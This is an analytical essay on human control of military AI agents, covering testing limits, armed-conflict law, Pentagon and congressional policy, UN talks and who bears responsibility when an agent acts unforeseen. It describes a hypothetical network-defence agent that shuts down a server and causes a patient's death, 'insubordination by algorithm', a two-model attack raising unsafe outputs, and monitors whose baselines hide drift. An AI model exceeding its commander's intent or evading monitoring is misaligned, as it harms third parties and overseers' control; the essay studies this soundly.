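| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes; they know the inputs in advance; the set of connected tools stays fixed | The agent suits a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules |
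| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process; evidence stays valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it is drift; corrections reach everything that depends on them in time |
| Composability | A component behaves in the whole system much as it did alone | Testers can re-establish confidence in the whole system; they can observe what agents pass to each other; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect emergent abilities or goals |
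| Supervisability | The operator has the understanding, authority and time to intervene | None: not assessed |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions. The evidence may be sound, and a programme may have completed every required test, but results from the tested system do not justify conclusions about the one in the field. They find no support in the public record for a broad claim such as "this planning agent is safe", but think narrower claims may become supportable as methods mature.

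To show that an agent's behaviour has changed, testers must first run it many times on the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. The spread of results gives a baseline for normal variation. Some monitors keep updating this baseline while the agent is in service, which can make a slow decline look normal, so Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well.

Agents need new tests when they are combined. In one cited experiment, an attacker who used two AI models together obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a military orchestrator, but it is a good reason to test the lieutenant's aircraft and boat subagents together.

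Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability, the last row of the table, because testing it requires experiments with people and a stable baseline for the agent's performance. This gap matters most for the controller, since all ten of their claims could hold for an agent that its controller was unable to supervise.

The review also contains no tests, the researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and many of the remedies come from preprints that nobody has validated in military command. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. The review gives good reasons to doubt a broad assurance, but "recoverable" is still a research hypothesis. A commander given one of the ten claims today would need to ask for the test that supports it.

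### What if nobody foresaw the situation?

People who set limits before deployment can only imagine the situations in which those limits will apply. Suppose a burning boat drifts into the terminal's zone with people in the water. The lieutenant would probably waive the ban at once so that an aircraft could look for survivors. The engineer who wrote the filter never considered such a case, so the aircraft turns away.

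The agent may also do something harmful that no rule covers. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for a system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. The paper also says that part of a human commander's value is the ability to change the pace of decisions. Annett and Giordano's later plan to embed intent in software has to address both points. Designers can't write a specific constraint against an action they didn't anticipate, but a general one, such as a locked radio or a fixed boundary, may still stop it.

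Santoro anticipates the objection that a situation may be too new for the model. He asks why one person under extreme time pressure would do better than a model trained on extensive operational data. He thinks careful rules made in advance matter most in unfamiliar situations, because intuition is most likely to fail there.

This argument is convincing when the person has the same information as the machine and almost no time, as in the Patriot battery. It is much weaker when the person has information the machine lacks. A soldier may know that white vans fill the road every Thursday because it is market day. Engineers could add this regular pattern to the model, but perhaps not before the next market day. In the case of the burning boat, the lieutenant knows why the zone exists and can see that the reason no longer outweighs the lives at stake. She can make that judgment without being better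 than the software at classification.

Santoro's comparison also leaves out how errors spread. Tired operators each make different mistakes, while a bad threshold produces the same mistake in every unit that uses it until someone changes the threshold. However, an engineer can correct the threshold in every unit at once, which no one can do with the habits of a thousand operators.

A trial could show which side is right about a particular system. Designers would fix the limits and thresholds, and an independent team would then write routine and unusual scenarios that the designers had not seen. The agent would run every scenario first under its limits alone, then with a controller who had 30 seconds and the agent's own display, and finally with a controller who had ten minutes and the raw reports. Evaluators would count the harmful actions each controller prevented, the sound actions each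 one blocked, and the threats that got through because those sound actions were blocked.

If the hurried controllers spoiled as many decisions as they corrected, even in the strange scenarios, Santoro would be right about last-minute overrides. If the controllers with ten minutes did much better, the best use of design might be to give them that time, for example by having an agent hold its position when it meets something outside its envelope. The answer could easily differ between a missile battery and a planning staff. It would also depend on how many harmless vans a force would accept hitting to stop one bomb, and a trial can't settle that.

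While her fleet is silent, the lieutenant has no reports and can't override anything, so she needs a different trial. It would compare the engineer's standard limits with limits she writes herself at 19:00, after an hour of rehearsing the night's most likely problems in simulation.

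## What human role do law and policy require?

The lieutenant on the coastal watch can set most of the limits on her fleet herself. If her boats carried weapons, the law of armed conflict would require people to make certain judgements before any boat attacked. Other rules come from the Pentagon, Congress, the United Nations and the companies that supply the software.

| Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
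| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | The states that joined it, which do not include the United States |
| Customary law of armed conflict | All states |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it |
| US targeting doctrine | US commanders, who can depart from it in exceptional circumstances |
| Limits proposed in the 2027 US defence bills | Nobody, unless Congress enacts them |
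| UN mandate of November 2026 | States in the talks, but only to work on an instrument |
| A supplier's terms of use | The supplier and the customer |

### Which judgements come before an attack?

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I turns these principles into practical precautions and assigns most of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

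| What they must do | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Before the attack | What the target is now |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm | During planning | What else could do the job |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Before deciding | Who is likely to be nearby, and what the strike would gain |
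| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | When selecting a target | Which other targets were available |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm excessive | Until it is too late to stop | What has changed |

"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States, which signed the protocol but never ratified it, accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary law, though not every detail of the protocol's wording.

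The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, so much of what software agents do, such as quarantining malware on their own side's computers, isn't an attack. But Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally. That duty would probably cover an agent that might disconnect a hospital's computers while blocking an intruder.

### Can an order that names only an objective be enough?

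One answer is yes, if the order's limits are tight enough. The protocol addresses people but doesn't specify how many steps of an attack they must choose themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. Suppose an officer sends a similar drone over a stretch of desert for two hours. She has confirmed that the only radars transmitting there belong to enemy air defences and that no civilians live nearby. She does not know which radar the drone will hit, but she can judge all the possible targets before launch, and the facts are unlikely to change much in two hours.

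The case for no is that Article 57 requires judgements about a particular attack. In the earlier example, an officer told a planning agent to cut an enemy brigade off from its fuel by Thursday. Suppose the agent could also order strikes without her approval. When she gives the order, she can't verify that a depot is military, because no one has identified it yet. She can't weigh the civilian harm either, because it depends on when the agent strikes. A bridge might carry two civilian cars an hour at 04:00 and 300 on a market morning, while destroying it would hurt the enemy equally at both times. If the agent drops an option that spares the bridges, no person compares the options' danger to civilians.

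The disagreement is partly about what counts as a single attack, which the protocol's definition doesn't settle. A single judgement at the start might cover the whole effort against the brigade's fuel if that effort is one attack, but if every strike is an attack, someone has to judge each one. An objective alone doesn't seem to be enough, because it contains too few of the facts that these judgements require. Limits on target type, place and time can supply those facts in the desert, but hardly in a town.

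In the original example, the officer approved the agent's second option before the aircraft struck. Her approval was the decision to attack, so the duties in Article 57 applied to it. She did not have to repeat all her staff's work. But checking the date of the depot report takes only seconds, so it would be hard to argue that she did everything feasible if she never looked.

Better software can make more precautions feasible. Bloomberg News reports that targeting experts have suggested automatically checking proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Once a force has such a check, it will find it harder to justify a strike on a school marked on one of those sites. A faster pace of operations makes fewer precautions feasible because it leaves less time for checks, though the commander has some control over the pace.

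### What does a weapons review cover?

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare" to determine whether using them would break international law in some or all circumstances. States must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon, possibly years before a controller types an order. No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them. The United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

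Legal reviews are easier for missiles than for agents because a missile's accuracy and the effect of its warhead stay much the same for years, while an agent may choose different targets after it gains a new database. It also isn't clear whether a planning agent counts as a "means or method of warfare" and therefore needs a review. The phrase should probably cover software that regularly determines which buildings appear on a target list, because its mistakes can kill as many people as a faulty guidance system. But a state that reads the phrase more narrowly can skip the review, and outsiders may never know.

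ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, to speed up legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, a Pentagon memo signed on 28 September 2026 set a target of ten days once reviewers have the information they need. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued the guidance in November, so the target may have changed.

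Under the original memo, anyone who rejected a commander's request to use such a system also had to sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar rule for approvals. This could make officials more likely to approve requests.

### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The Pentagon deliberately left the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. US diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security.

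The Department of Defense directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear feedback on the system's status. A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Hepworth and colleagues chose the opposite default for their evacuation vehicle, which exceeded its limit when a message failed. The vehicle was unarmed, so the directive wouldn't apply to it.

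Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. This rule works reasonably well when engineers release a new version, but less well when an agent's behavior changes through its own memory.

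The directive would apply to the systems in this table as follows.

| System | Covered? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed boat that selects and attacks ships by itself | Yes | Yes, normally twice |
| Uncrewed aircraft that attacks only targets a pilot has selected | Yes | No |
| Automatic gun that protects a staffed base from rockets while an operator can override it | Yes | No |
| The lieutenant's unarmed fleet | No | No |
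| Agent that defends or attacks computer networks | No | No |
| Planning agent that proposes targets | Probably not, because it is not a weapon system | No |

The line between the first two rows is not always clear. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of individual targets. Just Security describes a swarm that sets off to attack a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and finds that the tanks have scattered. If each tank can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within ten kilometres of the sighting, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A swarm that searches that area for tanks and decides which ones belonged to the original group is making much of the selection itself.

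The Pentagon can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Congress has passed a law on notification of such waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in the AGORA legislation database. The directive also does not apply outside the department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, notes that this excludes the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

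### Should the directive cover planning agents?

The law of armed conflict applies to any attack that planning and network agents contribute to. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care with AI and to remain responsible for it. They also call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is difficult for an agent that devises its own steps. But the principles don't require three senior officials to approve an agent before it starts proposing targets.

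*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would fit the way agents influence strikes.

A broad definition would be cumbersome, though. It might cover the subagent that forecasts fuel supplies, and the three officials could not review every new tool or prompt. A narrower rule could apply to agents that propose, rank or discard targets, and require a new review only when that function changes. The officials would then review the orchestrator that dropped the option that would have spared the bridges, but not the program that forecast the weather.

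The Pentagon had a chance to widen the directive's scope in 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by late November there was no public sign of a new version.

The memorandum also requires all AI that US national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The requirement covers planning and network agents as well as weapons. But it doesn't specify how quickly someone must be able to correct the system, or how much that person must understand.

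Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that a host country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace after an accident, giving enemies a reason to cause accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the senior review is in practice.

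### What if AI initiates the action?

The targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 applies to the work of planning agents because it sets out how US forces choose what to attack. It isn't classified, but the Joint Staff has not published it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported that it describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

A new chapter on the future of targeting suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

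The Pentagon replied that its AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets", the same assurance it gave about the Agent Network. This doesn't contradict the disputed passage, because the reply is about the present and the passage is about the future. The passage is also vague, since an "action" could be anything from redirecting a camera to launching a missile. Monitoring may be enough when the software redirects a camera, but the commander would need to make the judgements in Article 57 before it launched a missile, because it may be too late to cancel the attack afterwards.

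The doctrine states that AI-enhanced decisions raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any. The revised directive could provide them, but if it still applied only to weapon systems, it would not cover the software that prepares most of these decisions.

### Can a supplier limit how an armed force uses AI?

A company that sells an AI model can try to restrict its use by contract. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a dispute over such terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon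 took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

According to Bloomberg News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

The government's strongest argument is that commanders who answer to elected leaders should decide how a country fights. The June memorandum emphasises this chain of command. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade AI that troops depend on, or materially modify it without approval. Soldiers in the middle of an operation have good reason to want that guarantee.

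The argument for letting a supplier restrict how its model is used is that its engineers may know better than the customer where the model fails. A buyer under pressure to adopt AI quickly may not want to hear about those failures. But the engineers usually know much less than the military about the battlefield. A contract is also a weak way to protect third parties, because the two sides can change it in private and the military can buy from a competitor with looser terms.

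The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That may well be the intention, but the text is less direct. A contract clause that forbids a use also differs from a switch that lets the supplier turn the software off.

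Anthropic's condition on weapons would have had little effect on most of the agents described so far. A planning agent that narrows thousands of reports to three options is not a fully autonomous weapon if an officer then approves a strike. Bloomberg News reported that the Iran operations used the company's tools. Allowing "any lawful use", by contrast, makes the law the only limit, and lawyers still disagree about how much human judgement the law requires once an agent chooses the steps.

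### What would Congress require?

A Senate bill would resolve some of this uncertainty by statute. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The bill would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop its action, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give controllers adequate data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target it selected. The bill would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures and near misses.

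The records would be especially useful to investigators, provided ordinary software kept them. Monitoring data would be harder to provide, because an armed fleet under radio silence sends its controller nothing for most of the night. Officials would have to decide whether having no data could ever be "adequate".

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. Most of the bill's list concerns system features. A weapon could have a stop button, a clear display and complete logs even if its operator approved everything within two seconds.

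The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it covers planning agents. It would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". In July, Liang wrote that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

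A law could also set a minimum review time. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, a ten-minute minimum would keep nearly five teams busy on twelve-hour shifts. Air defence would need an exception, since a crew like the Patriot battery's may have only about a minute. An officer could easily evade the rule by leaving a proposal open for ten minutes without reading it, so the rule would work better if the system also recorded which evidence she opened.

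To certify a planning agent before buying it, the Pentagon could require an independent trial in which ordinary staff officers review the agent's proposals, some containing planted errors, at the expected pace. The supplier would pass only if the officers caught a set share of the errors. The trial would have to be repeated after major changes, and someone would have to choose the pass mark. The Pentagon office that would oversee testing under the Senate bill may struggle with the extra work, because the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

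### What did the UN talks decide?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

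UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty completed by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Several formal meetings were also cancelled that week because Russia objected to procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

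Support looked stronger in October, when 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. But a government can vote for a General Assembly resolution of this kind without being legally bound by it. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban landmines in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but several of the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

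The experts' draft wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a compromise between the American emphasis on judgement and the campaigners' emphasis on control. Like "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, "context-appropriate" does not specify how much is enough. An instrument would need at least a few fixed rules, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets in a populated area, before anyone could show that a state had broken it.

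The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could affect language-model agents, which may take different steps each time they run. States would have to decide whether this variation matters if the effects stay within known limits. A boat would be dangerous if it might attack a different type of ship each night, but hardly so just because it patrolled its sector in a slightly different order.

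The political scientist Ingvild Bode argues that norms of human control develop through the way armed forces design and use weapons as well as through negotiation. In her account, decades of automated air defence have made it seem normal for an operator to supervise a machine with little time or understanding. On that view, forces that approve hundreds of AI-assisted targets a day may be setting a standard before diplomats agree on one.

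In practice, humans can also keep a larger role. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether it attacked.

Diplomats are mainly discussing weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. If a treaty covers only those weapons, it will set no new limit on the agent that planned the strikes on the brigade's fuel, because an officer approved its plan and aircrews dropped the bombs.

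## Who is responsible for an action nobody specified?

The officer who approved the strikes on the brigade's fuel at least saw a plan first. An agent that acts without approval can cause harm that nobody ordered or expected, and someone then has to work out who should be held responsible.

Suppose a signals captain on night duty at a base in an allied country tells a network-defence agent to keep the command network running until 06:00. At 03:12 the agent detects an intruder entering through an old relay server. It could block the intruder's account, which takes four minutes and sometimes fails, or shut down the server, which takes two seconds. It shuts down the server, and the command network keeps running. But the server also carries blood-bank requests for a nearby civilian hospital, because the base lent the hospital capacity after a flood four years ago. Hospital staff take 50 minutes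 to notice the fault and switch to the telephone. By then, a patient waiting for blood has died.

The captain specified in her order only the result she wanted. A month earlier the colonel, who commands the operation, had allowed the agent to disconnect servers at night without approval. The agent judges a server's importance from the base's asset register, a list of machines and their uses, and the register described the relay as a spare. The agent's memory also contained records of three earlier incidents in which a quick shutdown had worked.

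| Who | What they knew | What they could foresee | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain (controller) | The agent could disconnect servers | It might cut off a service someone needed | Her order, by telling the agent to block accounts first |
| Colonel (commander) | Nobody would review shutdowns at night | A mistake might last until someone complained | The permission, by limiting it to servers his staff had checked |
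| Developer | The agent relied on the register, as the manual warned | Some registers would be out of date | The software, by making it check a server's live traffic |
| Approving official | The agent had passed tests on a network with a complete register | A real base might have an incomplete one | The conditions of approval |
| State | Its offices held all these facts, including the agreement with the hospital | Offices that didn't share facts would make mistakes | The rules on who keeps the register up to date |

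The captain could easily have protected the hospital if she had known about the arrangement. The clerk who filed the agreement knew about it but had never heard of the agent.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
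2. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator this control by specifying what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has more information than they do.
5. Some of its actions are therefore outside anyone's control, and nobody is responsible for them.

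Matthias illustrated the second step with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division of responsibility fails for a learning machine because it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

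The fourth step fits the hospital case well, since no captain could review a two-second shutdown. The third step fits only partly. The agent's memory of past successes may have influenced its choice, but a new copy with the same register might have done the same.

The first step seems too demanding, because we also blame people for failing to find out what they should have known. The colonel could have asked when anyone had last checked the register. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge. He says knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails. But surgeons and commanders routinely base decisions on such figures, and we expect them to answer for those decisions.

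Robert Sparrow (2007), in a paper that shares the title *Killer Robots* with Article 36's, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, without any malfunction. He reasoned as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the risk, or if the machine makes choices they could not predict.
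3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer.
5. Using such a machine in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for a death, he argues, we treat the dead like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that make this typical. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear responsibility.

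The weak point is the word "really" in the third step. If the agent at the base is just a complicated tool, the people who used it are still responsible for its choice of server. Sparrow has to show when a tool becomes something more, and he leaves that open. In 2007 he thought existing weapons were still comparable to artillery. But he also noticed that human approval may not solve the problem. If a pilot fired on an aircraft because an AI system had marked it as hostile, it would still be unclear who was responsible for the marking.

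### Responsibility for taking a known risk

An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place. We hold her responsible for the people those shells kill, even though she meant to hit something else. The same reasoning could apply to anyone who uses an agent knowing that it makes mistakes.

This fits the colonel best. Suppose the agent shuts down 300 servers a year, and tests have shown that one shutdown in 100 cuts off somebody outside the command network. He should expect about three such cases a year, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one, so he can't call the next one a surprise. He may still have a good defence, since an intruder in the command network could cause more deaths than three outages. Being responsible for the risk means he owes people that defence, and they may accept it.

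Sparrow finds it odd to treat a smart weapon as merely an unpredictable one, because we normally expect smart weapons to be more reliable. But an agent can be both more reliable and less predictable. It might stop more intruders than a fixed procedure would, while doing so in ways that are harder to foresee.

The known-risk reply is weakest when the order is only an objective, because nobody can say what kind of risk they accepted. An artillery officer can draw a circle on a map to show where a stray shell might land, then check for houses inside it. The captain's order gave her nothing similar to check. The agent might have shut down a server, locked out a user or rerouted traffic through an ally's network, and each could have harmed different people. A list of the machines the agent is allowed to touch would serve the same purpose as the circle only if someone had checked who depended on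 them.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for people to remain in control of a system and responsible for what it does. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and its moral significance.

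Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The agent failed this condition. It would have shut down the relay whether the server carried old files or blood requests, because it relied on the register. A tester could have found this by adding hospital traffic to a copy of the network and checking whether the agent's choice changed.

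When an order names only an objective, tracking is weakest where people disagree about which reasons matter. Almost everyone would want the agent to spare the hospital. It is less clear whether the agent should cut off an ally's weather service to keep the command network running, and the captain's order doesn't settle the question. The relevant reasons need not be hers, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of designers, legislators and others. This makes it easier to find a reason the agent should have followed, but harder to decide whose reason should take priority.

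Wood (2026) thinks tracking demands too much. His example is a thermostat that keeps his office at a set temperature. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood has a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. He still controls the thermostat, and he is at fault if he forgets to change the setting. This is a fair objection when the user knows the facts the machine lacks. But the captain didn't know about the hospital, and her agent could do much more than change a temperature.

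The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should check beforehand that the system will let him do his duty. If it fails because an engineer or inspector did a poor job, the responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

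In the hospital case, the captain could have asked at the start of her shift which servers the agent might disconnect. If a list was available and she ignored it, she is partly responsible. If the software offered no such list, that part of the responsibility belongs to the developer, and to the colonel and the official who accepted software that nobody could check this way.

Tracing is harder here than in the drunk driver's case, because the driver knows what drunk driving can do. An objective leaves so many possible actions open that each person involved might understand part of the danger without anyone understanding enough to meet the tracing condition. The system would then not have been under meaningful human control. That would be a good reason to criticise the people who put it into service, but it would not settle how much blame each of them bears for the patient's death.

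### Can limits set beforehand preserve responsibility?

Wood argues that people can remain responsible for a system even when it is off the loop, by setting limits before they launch it. This is a form of the control before deployment that Santoro favours. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop can be enough.

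Wood's main example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A soldier could use it away from building sites and farms, or at night when nobody is likely to be driving a bulldozer. He could also choose which sensors must agree before it fires. Suppose he sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and it hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood would still hold the soldier responsible, because he knew this risk when he chose to use the weapon.

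Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as decision-support software whose recommendations people follow without thinking for themselves. On his account, an officer who approves whatever a planning agent suggests may have less control than a soldier who carefully limits an autonomous weapon and then loses contact with it. This is a useful warning against treating approval as proof of responsibility, though it applies less to an officer who forms her own view before she opens the recommendation.

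Wood's argument holds only if the users act in good faith and know the system's weaknesses, the limits are narrow, and the system does not learn in the field. The agent at the base doesn't meet these conditions, because its memory influenced its choices and no one had limited which servers it could shut down.

The argument is therefore weakest for an order that states only an objective. Unlike "Destroy every armoured vehicle in this square", "Keep the network running" doesn't specify what will happen, to what, or where. Wood could reply that the captain had control and used it carelessly, just as someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun. That reply is convincing if she could have set limits and didn't bother, but unfair if the software let her enter only an objective and the colonel had ordered her to use it.

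The captain's order could meet more of Wood's conditions if she named twelve servers the agent may disconnect, required it to try blocking accounts first, and set an end time of 06:00. She would also need to know who uses those servers. An engineer would have to keep the agent's memory from changing its behaviour during the shift.

### Blame and legal guilt

These arguments are mainly about moral blame, and the law sets different thresholds for different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires only a causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The patient's family might receive compensation even if no court could convict anyone. Military law also has lesser offences. In the US forces, for example, a person can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect.

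Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor took part in. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a military commander liable if forces under his effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. The rule applies only if he knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The United States has not joined the court, but it accepts the general principle of command responsibility.

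The rule is hard to apply to software because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. The agent that shut down the server has no criminal intent, so it has committed no crime that the colonel could share guilt for. He also can't refer it to a court-martial. He can switch it off or have engineers correct it, but that is more like repairing a faulty gun than punishing a soldier.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, which may be useful for writing orders but is misleading for judging guilt. It makes more sense to judge the colonel on his decision to use the agent and the permissions he gave it. Suppose he had read reports of three earlier shutdowns that cut off civilian services. Those reports would count against him much as warnings about a violent platoon would, but he would be answering for his own decision to keep using the agent. He would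 still have command responsibility for the people under him, for instance if an officer deliberately used the agent to cut off a hospital.

### Does recklessness count?

Shutting down a server on the base's own network is not legally an attack, so the rules on unlawful attacks probably don't apply to the original case. Suppose instead that the colonel let the agent strike back, and it shut down a server in enemy territory that an intruder and a hospital both used. Many lawyers would treat that shutdown as an attack if the colonel could expect it to injure or kill people. Whether he was guilty of a war crime against the hospital would then depend largely on his state of mind.

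| The colonel's state of mind | Enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|
| He meant to cut off the hospital | Yes |
| He was virtually certain that this would happen | Probably, depending on the crime |
| He knew there was a serious risk and took it without good reason | Disputed |
| He should have known about the risk but didn't | Generally not |

The dispute is about recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The ICC's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" for its gravest breaches. The Red Cross commentary takes that word to include recklessness, as did the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when it tried General Stanislav Galić for the shelling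 and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

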